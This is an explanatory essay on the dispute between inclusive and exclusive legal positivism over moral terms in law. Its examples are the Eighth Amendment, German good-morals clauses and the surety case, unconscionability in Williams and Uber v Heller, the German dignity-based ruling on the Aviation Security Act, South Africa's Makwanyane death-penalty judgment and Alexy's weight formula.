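# Inclusive and exclusive legal positivism and the moral terms in constitutions

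## What inclusive and exclusive positivists disagree about

Legal positivism is the view that the law of a place depends on what people there have enacted, decided or practised, and never simply on what would be just or wise. Inclusive and exclusive positivists both accept this view but disagree about legal texts that use moral words. Many constitutions forbid cruel punishment or protect human dignity, and some treaties and civil codes refer to good faith and good morals. Inclusive positivists think that such a provision can make morality a test of valid law. Exclusive positivists think that it can only direct judges to use moral judgment, and that the law changes when the judges act on it.

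The standard example is the Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which the states ratified on 15 December 1791, according to the Reagan Library. The official text, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, bars excessive bail and excessive fines and ends "nor cruel and unusual punishments inflicted". One member of Congress opposed the clause from the start. In a speech reprinted in Justia's *Cruel and Unusual Punishments*, he argued that villains often deserve whipping, and perhaps the loss of their ears, and asked whether lawmakers would in future be "prevented from inflicting these punishments because they are cruel".

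Suppose Congress passes a statute that punishes mail theft by cropping the thief's ears, the president signs it, and no court has yet considered it. Suppose too that the punishment is cruel. Is the statute already invalid because it is cruel, or will it be invalid only if a court says so?

An inclusive positivist can answer that the punishment's cruelty is enough to make the statute invalid. The Constitution makes freedom from cruelty a condition of valid law, the statute fails that condition, and a court that strikes it down recognizes a defect that already existed. An exclusive positivist replies that cruelty as such cannot invalidate a statute. The Constitution gives judges a duty to decide whether the punishment is cruel and to refuse to apply it if it is, but the statute loses its force through their ruling, a dated event that anyone can look up. Earlier rulings can have the same effect.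 For example, if courts have already held that mutilation is cruel, an exclusive positivist will agree that the law prohibits ear-cropping before anyone brings a case. Both philosophers may expect and welcome the same judgment, but they disagree about whether the judges found the law or changed it.

### Validity and the rule of recognition

A norm is legally valid if it belongs to a legal system. Whether it is just, whether it works and whether anyone ought to obey it are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives the example of a historian, who can know that ancient Athenian law included the punishment of ostracism without any idea whether it was fair.

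Lawyers usually establish that a norm is valid by tracing it back to whatever authorised it. As the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen described it, a by-law is valid because a corporation made it under powers that the legislature conferred, and the legislature could confer them because the constitution allowed it to. The chain has to stop somewhere, and H. L. A. Hart, whose *The Concept of Law* (1961) set the terms of the modern debate, argued that it stops at a practice. Judges and other officials treat certain things as law, appeal to that shared standard when they argue, and criticise colleagues who depart from it. Hart called this standard the rule of recognition. It exists only because officials practise it, and no higher law authorises it. Hart held that a legal system exists only if officials accept such a rule and the population generally obeys the laws that satisfy it, though ordinary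 people need not know what the rule is.

Hart's example of a simple rule of recognition, as the Oxford legal scholar Thomas Adams recalls in *Criteria of Validity* (2025), was the British rule that whatever Parliament enacts is law. This rule is purely formal, so one can determine whether an Act is law by finding out whether it went through Parliament, without judging whether it is humane. The enactment is a social source, a fact about what people or institutions did or said that one can establish without moral argument. Court rulings and customs are also social sources.

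All positivists think that law rests ultimately on social facts, which Wilfrid Waluchow (2001), in *Legal positivism, inclusive versus exclusive*, calls the social thesis. They also think, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* puts it, that there are possible legal systems with no moral constraints on validity. A country whose officials followed Hart's simple British rule to the letter would have such a system. If its Parliament enacted ear-cropping, ear-cropping would be the law there, and positivists of both kinds would say so even if they campaigned against it.

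Lawyers sometimes use "positivist" as an insult for a judge who applies every rule to the letter, however pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on positivism says it is doubtful that anyone ever held that doctrine, and the doctrine has no bearing on the dispute between inclusive and exclusive positivists.

### Three positions on moral tests

An inclusive positivist holds that a legal system may, but need not, make moral merit a test of legal validity. Whether a system does so depends on the practice of its officials. Other writers call this view soft positivism or incorporationism, and Hart endorsed it in a postscript published after his death.

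Exclusive positivists hold that moral merit cannot be a test of legal validity in any legal system, whatever words its constitution contains. Joseph Raz, the leading defender of this position, based it on the sources thesis, the claim that one can identify the existence and content of all law from social sources alone, without moral reasoning.

Ronald Dworkin, the most influential critic of positivism, rejected both views. He held that moral considerations always help determine what the law is, because the law consists of whatever follows from the principles that best fit and justify a community's legal practice. On his account, this is true even when a legal text contains no moral words, so morality helps determine what a speed limit requires as well as what the Eighth Amendment requires, though people seldom have reason to argue about the speed limit.

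The three positions amount to different answers about which kinds of legal system can exist.

| | A system in which moral merit is no part of what determines valid law | A system in which moral merit is part of what determines valid law |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive positivism | Possible | Possible |
| Exclusive positivism | The only kind possible | Impossible |
| Dworkin | Impossible | The only kind possible |

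Inclusive positivists therefore agree with Dworkin that the validity of an American statute may depend on whether it is cruel, but they disagree with him about why. They think cruelty affects validity in the United States only because Americans wrote the clause and their officials treat it as binding. Leslie Green (2008), in *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals*, identifies where inclusive and exclusive positivists disagree. The social thesis allows law to depend on merit as long as social facts have created that dependence. The sources thesis, which exclusive positivists hold, rules out dependence on any kind of merit, so a rule's inefficiency is no better reason than its inhumanity to doubt that it is law.

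The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) observes that if exclusive positivists are right, citizens, officials and machines built to obey the law can in principle find out what the law is from the record of enactments, rulings and customs, without a theory of morality. If inclusive positivists are right and the legal system contains a moral test, these people and machines must sometimes work out what is in fact cruel or unfair, and if they get the morality wrong, they will also get the law wrong.

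### A dispute about possibility

Inclusive positivists claim only that a legal system with moral criteria of validity is conceivable without contradiction. Kenneth Einar Himma, who defends this claim, stresses in *The Logic of Showing Possibility Claims* that it is not about any existing legal system. Dworkin and the older natural lawyers have to accept it too, since they thought that law by its nature answers to morality, and whatever is necessarily so is also possible.

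Exclusive positivism is the bolder thesis, because a single counterexample would refute it. If the Eighth Amendment makes cruelty a ground of legal invalidity, then moral tests of validity are possible and exclusive positivism is false. If an exclusive positivist showed instead that American courts treat the clause purely as an instruction to judges, inclusive positivism would lose its most popular illustration but could still be true, since some other legal system, real or imagined, might have a moral test of validity.

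Exclusive positivists therefore argue from the concept of law, looking for a feature that every legal system must have and that a moral test of validity would contradict. Raz thought this feature was law's claim to authority. Inclusive positivists have mostly replied by attacking the premises of such arguments, but Himma concedes that refuting an argument that moral tests of validity are impossible does not show that they are possible. He compares this to the debate over whether the idea of a perfect God is coherent. One side alleges a contradiction, for example between perfect mercy and perfect justice, and the other explains it away without proving that there are no others.

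Green warns that inclusive positivism does not follow from the positivist denial that law must pass moral tests. Both camps can accept that denial, because it leaves open whether such tests sometimes apply to law or never do. Inclusive positivists need a separate argument that the tests sometimes apply.

Inclusive and exclusive positivists disagree only about whether a norm's being law can depend on its being morally acceptable. This does not divide them over whether laws are good or whether people should obey them. Both camps think that valid laws can be wicked, and so did Dworkin. Raz denied that there is even a defeasible general duty to obey the law, including in a just state, and Hart thought that unfair laws create no such duty. Neither camp has to say that law and morality are unconnected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on positivism describes many necessary connections,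 among them that law deals with moral matters, and Green adds that it always makes sense to ask whether a legal system is just.

### Morality as a filter and morality as a ground

Inclusive positivists may mean either of two things by a moral test. The more cautious version treats morality as a necessary condition of validity. A norm must first come from a recognised source, such as an Act of Congress, and must then also satisfy some moral standard. Such a test can remove norms from the legal system but cannot add any. The ear-cropping example fits this pattern, as does any other constitutional ban on unjust legislation. If the American example supports inclusive positivism at all, it supports this version.

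The more ambitious version treats morality as a sufficient condition, so a norm can be law because it is right, even if nobody enacted it. The usual example is the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong, which common-law judges have relied on and which Dworkin famously used to challenge Hart. Dworkin thought that such principles have legal force because of their moral appeal, not because any decision laid them down. An inclusive positivist can accept this about a particular legal system and add that the principles have that force only because its officials accept moral soundness as a ground of law. Jules Coleman and Matthew Kramer have defended versions of this view.

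The ambitious version needs some restriction to be believable. If moral correctness were enough to make a norm law, every moral duty would be a legal one, including the duty to keep a promise to have dinner with a friend. A rule of recognition that admitted moral principles would have to specify which ones and when, for instance only where no enactment or precedent covers the case. Even then, the ambitious version is harder for a positivist to defend than the filter, because no one decided the norm's content and the only social fact supporting it is the officials' habit of treating such norms as law. Adams, who accepts neither camp's account, calls the filter the most plausible and intuitive form of inclusive positivism.

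Adams nonetheless thinks that the filter misdescribes constitutional practice. A statute that offends the Constitution, he argues, has legal effect until a court sets it aside, and a court can only invalidate what was valid to begin with. On this view, constitutional limits impose duties on judges but do not set conditions for a statute's existence. The argument bears on how to classify the ear-cropping statute before any ruling, which lawyers dispute for their own reasons. It is weaker against the claim that a legal system could make validity depend on morality, because to refute that claim Adams has to show that no legal system could treat its moral limits as conditions of validity. He does hold that the criteria of validity are formal in every legal system.

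Exclusive positivists deny that morality can be either a filter on legal validity or a ground of it, because either way someone would have to reason morally to discover what the law already is.

### What is right and what people think is right

The dispute concerns critical morality, not conventional morality. Critical morality is what is in fact right or wrong, while conventional morality is what some community believes to be right or wrong. Green calls them "valid" and "positive" morality. They differ, for example, when a whole society approves of something that is wrong.

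Exclusive positivists can accept a legal test that refers to conventional morality. Suppose the Eighth Amendment forbade whatever punishments most Americans regard as cruel. A judge could then decide whether the ear-cropping statute was constitutional by finding out what Americans think. The judge's own opinion of ear-cropping would be irrelevant, and the statute would pass the test if the public came to approve of the practice. What people believe is a social fact, like what Parliament enacted, so a judge could apply the test without reasoning about right and wrong.

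Courts often use moral language for a test that depends on social facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on positivism gives the example of the Supreme Court of Canada, which treats a publication as criminally obscene only if it is harmful. By "harmful", the court means what the community regards as degrading or intolerable, although the word suggests John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others.

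Inclusive and exclusive positivists disagree only when a clause refers to critical morality, under which a punishment could be cruel even if the public, the legislature and every court so far had thought it acceptable. A moral clause is evidence for inclusive positivism only if officials apply it as a reference to critical morality, and the wording alone will seldom show whether they do.

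## Good morals, good faith and unconscionability in private law since 1900

When two people sign a contract, they use a legal power to make norms for themselves. Many legal systems refuse to recognise those norms if the contract is immoral. If a contract can be invalid because it is immoral, inclusive positivists seem to have a moral test of validity in everyday private law, without relying on a constitution.

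### General clauses in the German Civil Code

The German Civil Code (*BGB*) came into force in 1900. Its drafters wrote in very abstract terms because they wanted one body of rules to cover every situation. Since they could not list every way in which one person might take advantage of another, they included some general clauses, which are provisions with deliberately open wording. Tina de Vries explains in *Invalidity Rules in the German Civil Code* (2022) that a general clause refers the reader to standards outside the law, which may be moral, political or economic.

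Section 138(1) of the German Civil Code makes a legal transaction void if it offends *gute Sitten*, literally "good morals". The official English translation uses "public policy", which omits the reference to morals. Section 242 obliges a debtor to perform as good faith requires, with regard to customary practice. Under section 826, anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends good morals must pay compensation.

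A contract that violates section 138 is void from the start. Section 242 is milder. According to *Persönliche Sicherheiten naher Angehöriger*, a study of guarantees given by close relatives, a party to a contract that is valid under section 138 may still act against good faith by insisting on performance. Section 826 governs conduct rather than contracts. Section 138 is therefore the most useful of the three to inclusive positivists, because on its face it makes morality a condition of a norm's validity.

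In their official commentary of 1888, which de Vries quotes, the drafters admitted that section 138 gave judges a discretion previously unknown in large areas of the law and that judges might make mistakes, but they trusted the conscientiousness of the German judiciary. This supports the exclusive positivist view that a moral clause gives judges a power. Yet the drafters also predicted that judges would apply the provision only in its intended sense, which assumes that it had a sense they could get wrong.

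### The decency formula of 1901

From 1901 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, held that a transaction was immoral if it offended the sense of decency of all who think fairly and justly. What people find indecent is a factual question about conventional morality, but a judge cannot identify the people who think fairly and justly without a view about what is fair and just. If most of the moneylenders in a town approved of a sharp practice, a judge could still condemn it on the ground that they were not fair-minded.

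Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1954), took the formula to refer to conventional morality. It equated those who think fairly and justly with the legal community, and held that whatever contradicts that community's sense of right offends good morals. Critics whom de Vries cites doubt that judges ever investigate what the community thinks. They call the formula pseudo-empirical because the judge decides at his desk what decent people think, without consulting anyone.

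Helmut Haberstumpf tested the formula against the published reasons of the Bundesgerichtshof, West Germany's highest civil court and the successor to the Reichsgericht, in *Die Formel vom Anstandsgefühl aller billig und gerecht Denkenden in der Rechtsprechung des BGH* (1976). He asked whether judgments could be deduced from the formula, as they could if the legislature had given it a definite descriptive meaning before any court applied it. He found that the court drew the formula's meaning variously from the legal order as a whole, the values that people collectively hold, and the social norms that they actually follow. These sources can conflict, and the court had no settled way of ranking them. He concluded that the formula was empty and that judges chose whichever standard led to a result that fit their own sense of justice.

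He did not think this improper. He compared a judge's sense of justice to the observations against which scientists test hypotheses, though he warned that judges might turn the prejudices of the upper middle class into law for everyone. He picked his sample of decisions arbitrarily, and published reasons show how a court justified its rulings, not necessarily how it reached them. Still, if he was right, the courts' practice supports inclusive positivism less than the wording of section 138 does. On the inclusive view, a moral test exists only if officials accept one, and these judges seem to have had no settled view of what they were testing for.

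One of Haberstumpf's three standards, the legal order itself, is part of the law. Lawyers had looked to it from the beginning. Gottlieb Planck, one of the code's principal drafters, wrote in 1903 that a transaction that violates the great principles of modern law, such as freedom of conscience or freedom of trade, is always immoral as well.

### The flight into general clauses

The jurist Justus Wilhelm Hedemann at first admired these provisions. A Russian-language book by Slivickiy (1914) quotes his view that section 826 had been a powerful and decidedly beneficial influence, and that its development was far from finished. But in a short book published in 1933, *Die Flucht in die Generalklauseln* ("The Flight into General Clauses"), Hedemann complained that courts escaped into these clauses whenever the ordinary rules were inconvenient. He thought the habit made legal reasoning lazy and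 decisions unpredictable, and he feared that it would open the way to arbitrary rule.

The Nazi government did not need to amend section 138(1). In 1936 the Reichsgericht held that a grossly unequal contract was void if the attitude of the party who benefited offended *gesundes Volksempfinden*, a Nazi slogan meaning "healthy popular sentiment". De Vries reports that the courts' concern moved from protecting the weaker party to serving the regime's economic policy, and that the regime wanted to use good morals to exclude people it regarded as outsiders. After the war, East German lawyers kept the decency formula too, and argued that what fair-minded people think depends on their class.

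Inclusive positivists can say that the Nazi judges misapplied section 138 if the section refers to what is in fact right. On their own theory, though, whether it does depends on officials, many of whom had by then accepted the regime's ideology as the standard. An exclusive positivist would say that the judges had a legal power and used it wickedly. This account describes what happened without settling what "good morals" meant in 1936, but it leaves less room to say that the judges broke the law.

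### Lüth and the surety case

West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tied the general clauses to the basic rights listed in the 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. In 1950 Erich Lüth, the head of Hamburg's press office, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. Two film companies sued under section 826, and a Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Lüth and Elfes*, the Hamburg court reasoned that Lüth could not lawfully impair Harlan's ability to work because no court had convicted Harlan of anything connected with Nazism.

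Lüth complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled for him in *BVerfGE 7, 198* (1958). The court accepted that the general clauses measure conduct by "extralegal standards". But it held that judges who apply them must start from the values that society has adopted in its constitution, and it described the clauses as "points of entry" for basic rights into private law. It found that the Hamburg judges had not given enough weight to freedom of expression, and that a call for a boycott was not always immoral.

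After Lüth, judges deciding what good morals required had to look first at the Basic Law, which is an enacted text and so a social source. This made the clauses easier for exclusive positivists to explain, but it did not remove moral reasoning, because the Basic Law contains moral words such as "dignity" and judges must weigh its rights against each other.

The most important later case concerned a woman who guaranteed her father's debts. According to the ruling, translated in Ulrike Babusiaux's *Comparative Private Law* (2019), an estate agent asked a savings bank in 1982 to double his credit limit to 100,000 marks, and the bank asked for security. His daughter, aged 21, signed a guarantee for the full sum plus additional obligations. She had no assets or vocational training and earned 1,150 marks a month in a fish factory. The bank's employee told her that she was not "entering into any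 big obligation" and that he only needed the signature for his records. Her father later went into shipping. In 1986 the bank called in about 2.4 million marks of credit and claimed 100,000 marks from her. By early 1992, when she was a single mother on social assistance, the debt had grown to about 160,000 marks.

She lost at first instance, won on appeal and lost again in 1989 in the Bundesgerichtshof, which held that an adult knows a guarantee is risky and is free to take the risk. In 1993 the Constitutional Court overturned the judgment. According to De Vries, it reasoned that the Basic Law protects private autonomy, the freedom to arrange one's own affairs, so civil courts must use sections 138 and 242 to review a contract that burdens one side unusually heavily and results from structurally unequal bargaining power.

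The Bundesgerichtshof, in *BGH NJW 1994, 1341* (1994), then held that the guarantee was void under section 138(1). It also stated that, as a general rule, a bank may not ask for a guarantee from a customer's child who is inexperienced in business, has no interest of their own in the loan and will probably be unable to pay it off for a long time. The court expressly abandoned its earlier view.

Many private lawyers resented these interventions. *Constitutional Control of Marital Agreements II*, on the Constitutional Court's extension of its review to agreements between spouses, reports that they thought the field was safe with the ordinary courts.

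### Unconscionability in the United States and Canada

Common-law courts use the word "unconscionable" for a similar purpose. Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, applies to sales of goods. If a court finds that a contract or clause was unconscionable when made, it may refuse to enforce the contract or clause, or may enforce the contract without the clause. The German provision makes an immoral transaction void without mentioning judges, while the American provision sets out what a court may do, which is much closer to the exclusive positivist account of moral clauses.

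The leading case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1965. Ora Lee Williams, who lived on a government stipend of 218 dollars a month, had bought household goods from the store on credit since 1957. Under the small print, the store kept ownership of everything she had bought until she had paid for all of it. In 1962 she bought a stereo for about 515 dollars and soon missed a payment. The store tried to take back the stereo and goods from earlier years, although she had paid about 1,400 of the 1,800 dollars her purchases had cost. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that a contract is unconscionable if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. Lawyers now call the first element procedural unconscionability and the second substantive unconscionability. The court sent the case back for findings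 on whether Williams's contracts met this test.

Two features of the judgment bear on the positivists' dispute. Section 2-302 was not yet in force in Washington when Williams signed, so Wright had to decide whether courts could refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts without it. The lower court had condemned the store's conduct but found no legal ground for relief. Wright held that the common law already allowed courts to refuse enforcement. He also approved the contract scholar Arthur Corbin's suggestion that judges ask whether terms are extreme "according to the mores and business practices of the time and place". This is a test of conventional morality, so exclusive positivists can accept it, even if judges often rely on their own consciences when applying it.

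In *Uber Technologies v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a contract between Uber and David Heller, who delivered food in Toronto for 400 to 600 dollars a week. The contract sent any dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands, at an initial cost of about 14,500 US dollars. The majority held that a contract is unconscionable if unequal bargaining power leads to an improvident bargain, even if the stronger party did not know of the other's weakness. Justice Russell Brown agreed that Heller could sue in Ontario but rejected the majority's reasoning on unconscionability because, in an objection similar to Hedemann's, he thought it would make contracts much less certain.

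### A test of validity or a power of judges

Whether the daughter owed the bank 100,000 marks was a question about her legal duties. If the answer depended on whether the guarantee was immoral, then morality helped determine what the law required of her. Exclusive positivists might object that contracts are not law, and that section 138 has a social source, since the legislature enacted it, and merely decides which agreements have legal consequences. But that decision still determines whether the daughter had a legal duty to pay.

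Their better reply is that the law did not settle the answer until a court gave it, because section 138 grants judges a directed power, one they must use according to a stated standard. The surety case fits this account in one way, since the country's highest civil court thought the guarantee binding in 1989 and announced a different rule five years later. An exclusive positivist can say that the court changed the law and applied the change to an old contract, as courts commonly do when they overrule themselves.

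An inclusive positivist will answer that the court did not say this. It held that the guarantee was void because of the circumstances in which the daughter signed it in 1982, so by its own reasoning the 1989 judgment was mistaken. The wording of section 138 fits that reading. But judges regularly present new rules as the correct reading of old ones, so their language is weak evidence of whether they found the law or made it. The exclusive positivist can also say that Lüth and the Basic Law already required civil courts to take basic rights into account in 1989, so the Bundesgerichtshof could have been wrong about those sources without being wrong about morality.

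### How case groups turn a moral word into a rule

German lawyers usually begin by asking whether a contract belongs to a case group, a class of contracts that courts have already condemned, rather than whether it is immoral. Each group has its own conditions. Usury is the oldest example. Section 138(2) voids a bargain in which one party exploits another's predicament or inexperience to obtain a clearly disproportionate return. When a lender's conduct did not meet all these conditions, courts used section 138(1) instead. By the 1980s the Bundesgerichtshof generally treated interest at about twice the market rate as a conspicuous disproportion, a condition that lawyers can check by calculation.

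Family guarantees followed a similar course. De Vries mentions that a Dresden court had already condemned one in 1910. A poor young woman who lived with her parents had guaranteed their overdue loan in return for an eight-day extension. After 1994 a bank could consult a list of conditions about the child's age, experience, income and interest in the loan. One can establish most of these without deciding what is right.

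Exclusive positivists would expect this pattern if judges use a power and precedent gradually fixes the result. However, German courts are not generally bound by precedent as common-law courts are, and some lower courts refused to follow the Bundesgerichtshof on family guarantees during the 1980s. In rejecting the older rulings, they appealed to the clause itself, as though the case group were only an attempt to state what good morals required. Inclusive positivists can therefore accept that case groups usually spare lawyers the moral question but deny that they replace it.

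## Human dignity and proportionality review since 1949

The Basic Law, which has guided German judges on questions of good morals since Lüth, opens with a moral term. Article 1(1) declares human dignity inviolable and requires all state authority to respect and protect it. When a court strikes down a statute for violating dignity, morality seems to invalidate some legislation, as the more cautious inclusive positivists say it can.

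### Why drafters wrote dignity into constitutions

Few constitutions mentioned dignity before 1945. The United Nations Charter of 1945 and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 affirmed it in response to governments that had enslaved and murdered people they considered worthless. The Parliamentary Council, which drafted West Germany's Basic Law in 1948 and 1949, put dignity in the first article for the same reason. Its members disagreed about the basis of dignity. Some wanted to refer to God or natural law, while Theodor Heuss, later the country's first president, described the clause as an uninterpreted thesis.

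Parliament can amend most of the Basic Law by two-thirds majorities in both chambers. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the principles in Article 1 (human dignity) or Article 20 (democracy and the rule of law), or certain features of the federal system. So if dignity is a moral test, that test applies even to constitutional amendments. In 1998 Parliament amended the Basic Law to let the police bug suspects' homes. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by reading it narrowly, but two judges dissented because they thought the amendment was invalid.

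South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 gave every person the right to have their dignity respected and protected. Section 10 of the 1996 Constitution adds that everyone has inherent dignity, and section 1 lists dignity among the values on which the state rests. The textbook chapter *The Rights to Dignity and Life* accordingly treats it as both a right and a value. Every part of the Constitution can be amended, but changing section 1 requires the votes of three-quarters of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces.

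### The German Aviation Security Act

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's headquarters in Frankfurt. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005 with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. Six people challenged the provision because they often flew. The Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006).

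The Federal Constitutional Court gave two independent reasons for voiding section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act, one based on human dignity and the other on the wording and structure of the Basic Law. The Basic Law lets the federation use the armed forces to help after natural disasters and grave accidents. The judges held that this help could not include military weapons and that the whole government, not a single minister, had to decide on a deployment that affected several states. This second reason alone was enough to void the provision. In 2012 the court's two senates jointly abandoned part of that reasoning and allowed military weapons in exceptional catastrophes. The ruling on dignity still stood, and in 2013 the court treated another challenge to section 14(3) as moot because the provision was already void.

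The other reason combined text, precedent and morality. Article 2(2) protects life but allows Parliament to authorise interference by statute. The judges held that such a statute must also respect dignity, which they interpreted using the "object formula" from their earlier rulings. Under this formula, the state may not turn a person into a mere object of its action. The jurist Günter Dürig had developed it in the 1950s from Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as means. The court had relied on the formula in 1977, for example, when it reviewed life imprisonment.

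No precedent had settled whether shooting down a hijacked plane treats its passengers as objects. The judges argued, without citing an earlier decision, that it does, because the passengers cannot escape or influence what happens and the state would be killing them as a means to save others.

They also rejected several defences of the Act:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. The judges called this idea a "preposterous fiction".
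- It makes no difference that the passengers may be about to die anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live. Officials on the ground would also seldom know that the passengers were doomed.
- Passengers are not part of the weapon. To say that they are is to treat them as things.
- Even if citizens must sometimes sacrifice their lives to save the state from destruction, a hijacking does not threaten the state's existence.
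- The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

The judges' reasoning is moral, and someone who accepts the object formula could dispute it. Shooting down the plane would save just as many people on the ground if it carried no passengers, so one could argue that the passengers' deaths are a side effect and not a means. The judges also held that all lives have equal value, so their conclusion depends on a moral difference between killing the passengers and failing to save the people below. An inclusive positivist can say that Article 1(1) already prohibited the killing and the judges recognised this, while an exclusive positivist can say that precedent supplied the formula and the judges made new law by extending it to the passengers.

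### The four steps of proportionality review

The judges did not weigh the passengers' lives against those on the ground. They did weigh lives when they considered a plane that carried only hijackers. They held that shooting it down would not violate dignity, because it holds the hijackers responsible for what they have chosen to do. It would still interfere with their right to life, so the judges applied proportionality review, a test of whether the state may limit a right. The test has four steps:

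1. The measure must have a legitimate aim. Saving lives on the ground was one.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve the aim. The judges thought that there could be cases in which officials knew that only hijackers were aboard and that falling debris would not harm anyone.
3. It must be necessary, meaning that no equally effective measure would restrict the right less. Airport screening and searches could not prevent every hijacking.
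4. Its benefits must justify the harm to the right. German lawyers call this balancing step proportionality in the strict sense. The hijackers would almost certainly die, but they had created the danger and could end it at any time, so the judges gave the interference less weight.

Suitability and necessity are mostly questions of fact. At the balancing step, the judges had to decide how far a person's responsibility for a danger weakens their claim to protection, which is a moral question. The judges' answer had no practical effect, because the provision was void for lack of federal power anyway.

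### The death penalty in South Africa

South Africa's Constitutional Court opened on 14 February 1995 and, according to Jayaram's *It is 20 years since a great anti-death penalty judgement*, began hearing a death penalty case the next day. The case, usually called *S v Makwanyane*, concerned two men sentenced to death for four murders. The drafters of the interim constitution could not agree about capital punishment and left the question to the court. The government thought the penalty unconstitutional, but the Attorney General of the Witwatersrand, whose office was independent, defended it.

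Arthur Chaskalson, president of the Constitutional Court of South Africa, wrote the leading judgment in *The State versus T Makwanyane and M Mchunu* (1995). He began with section 11(2) of the interim constitution, which banned "cruel, inhuman or degrading" punishment without defining those words. Chaskalson thought execution was plainly cruel in the ordinary sense, but he asked whether it was cruel within the meaning of the constitution, read as a whole. Section 9 gave every person a right to life without any exception, whereas the United States Constitution mentions capital crimes. This unqualified right gave Chaskalson a reason not to follow American and Indian rulings that had upheld the death penalty, so the legal scholar Klaasen goes too far in writing that the interim constitution offered the judges no guidance.

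The bill of rights was new, so there were no South African precedents on whether it allowed the death penalty. The constitution let judges consider foreign cases, and Chaskalson found that foreign courts disagreed. Hungary's Constitutional Court had struck down the death penalty, while Tanzania's Court of Appeal had held in January 1995 that it was cruel and degrading but still lawful, because society could judge it necessary. Chaskalson held that in South Africa the court had to decide whether it was necessary. He assumed that most South Africans supported the death penalty for the worst murders but denied that this decided the case, since the bill of rights existed partly to protect outcasts from the majority.

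After finding the death penalty cruel, Chaskalson asked whether the state could justify it. Section 33 required the state to show that a limit on the right was reasonable, justifiable in an open and democratic society based on freedom and equality, and necessary. The state's main argument was deterrence, but the Attorney General admitted that nobody had proved that execution deterred murder better than long imprisonment. Courts had imposed 243 death sentences since 1990, and the appeal court had confirmed 143 of them, while there were about 20,000 murders a year. Chaskalson thought the likelihood of being caught and punished was a far greater deterrent. He gave retribution less weight than life and dignity, and noted that the state does not blind people who blind others. All eleven judges agreed that the death penalty was unconstitutional.

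Chaskalson wrote that the outcome depended on interpreting the constitution, "not upon a moral judgment" about whether murderers deserve its protection. He rejected the Attorney General's argument that murderers forfeit their right to life because the constitution gave that right to everyone. But the text did not specify how much weight retribution should have. He found some support for limiting that weight in its closing provision, which called for understanding instead of vengeance and for *ubuntu*, an African ideal of humaneness and solidarity.

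Justice Yvonne Mokgoro wrote that judges must often look to values outside the text when they balance rights, and that they should state those values so that others can criticise them. She distinguished enduring values from changing public opinion. This supports an inclusive reading, on which the clause refers to what is in fact cruel. But Justice Sydney Kentridge also surveyed other democracies and found that most had abolished the death penalty for murder, with India and the United States as the main exceptions. A judge can establish that without moral argument, so exclusive positivists can accept it as part of the test.

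South Africa's 1996 Constitution kept proportionality review in section 36. The Constitutional Court of South Africa explains in its public guide, *The limitation clause*, that the extent of a restriction must match the importance of its aim. Courts that follow a similar method can still disagree about the same punishment. In September 2024 Taiwan's Constitutional Court upheld the death penalty for the gravest murders, subject to strict procedural conditions.

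### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy defends balancing as a rational procedure. As Wang (2010), in *Incorporation by Balancing*, explains, Alexy distinguishes between rules and principles. A rule applies or does not apply. A principle requires that something be realised as far as the facts and other norms allow, so judges have to weigh conflicting principles against each other. In Alexy's view, the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He expresses this as a formula:

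Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

Here *i* is the principle that the measure harms and *j* is the principle that it serves. *I* is the seriousness of the harm that the measure does to *i*, or that *j* would suffer without the measure. *W* is the principle's abstract weight, and *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions. Alexy grades *I* and *W* as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4. *R* is 1 for reliable assumptions, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for those that are not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the harmed principle prevails. If it is below 1, the measure is justified. If it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the measure may stand.

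One of Alexy's examples is a 1992 Federal Constitutional Court case. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a Düsseldorf court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. Alexy treats the award as a serious harm to freedom of expression, with a value of 4. He grades the insult "born murderer" as at most a moderate harm to the officer, with a value of 2, because the magazine attached similar mock labels to other people. The abstract weights and the reliability of the assumptions are equal on both sides and cancel out, so the result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and freedom of expression prevails. The word "cripple" was seriously humiliating, so the result is 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and the Constitutional Court had no reason to reject compensation for it.

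Chaskalson used no numbers, but one can express his view of deterrence in the same way. Execution does serious and certain harm to the right to life, which gives 4 × 1 = 4. The murders it might prevent are equally serious. But if the claim that execution prevents more murders than prison does is merely not evidently false, that side is worth 4 × ¼ = 1, and the right to life prevails.

### Whether balancing is moral reasoning

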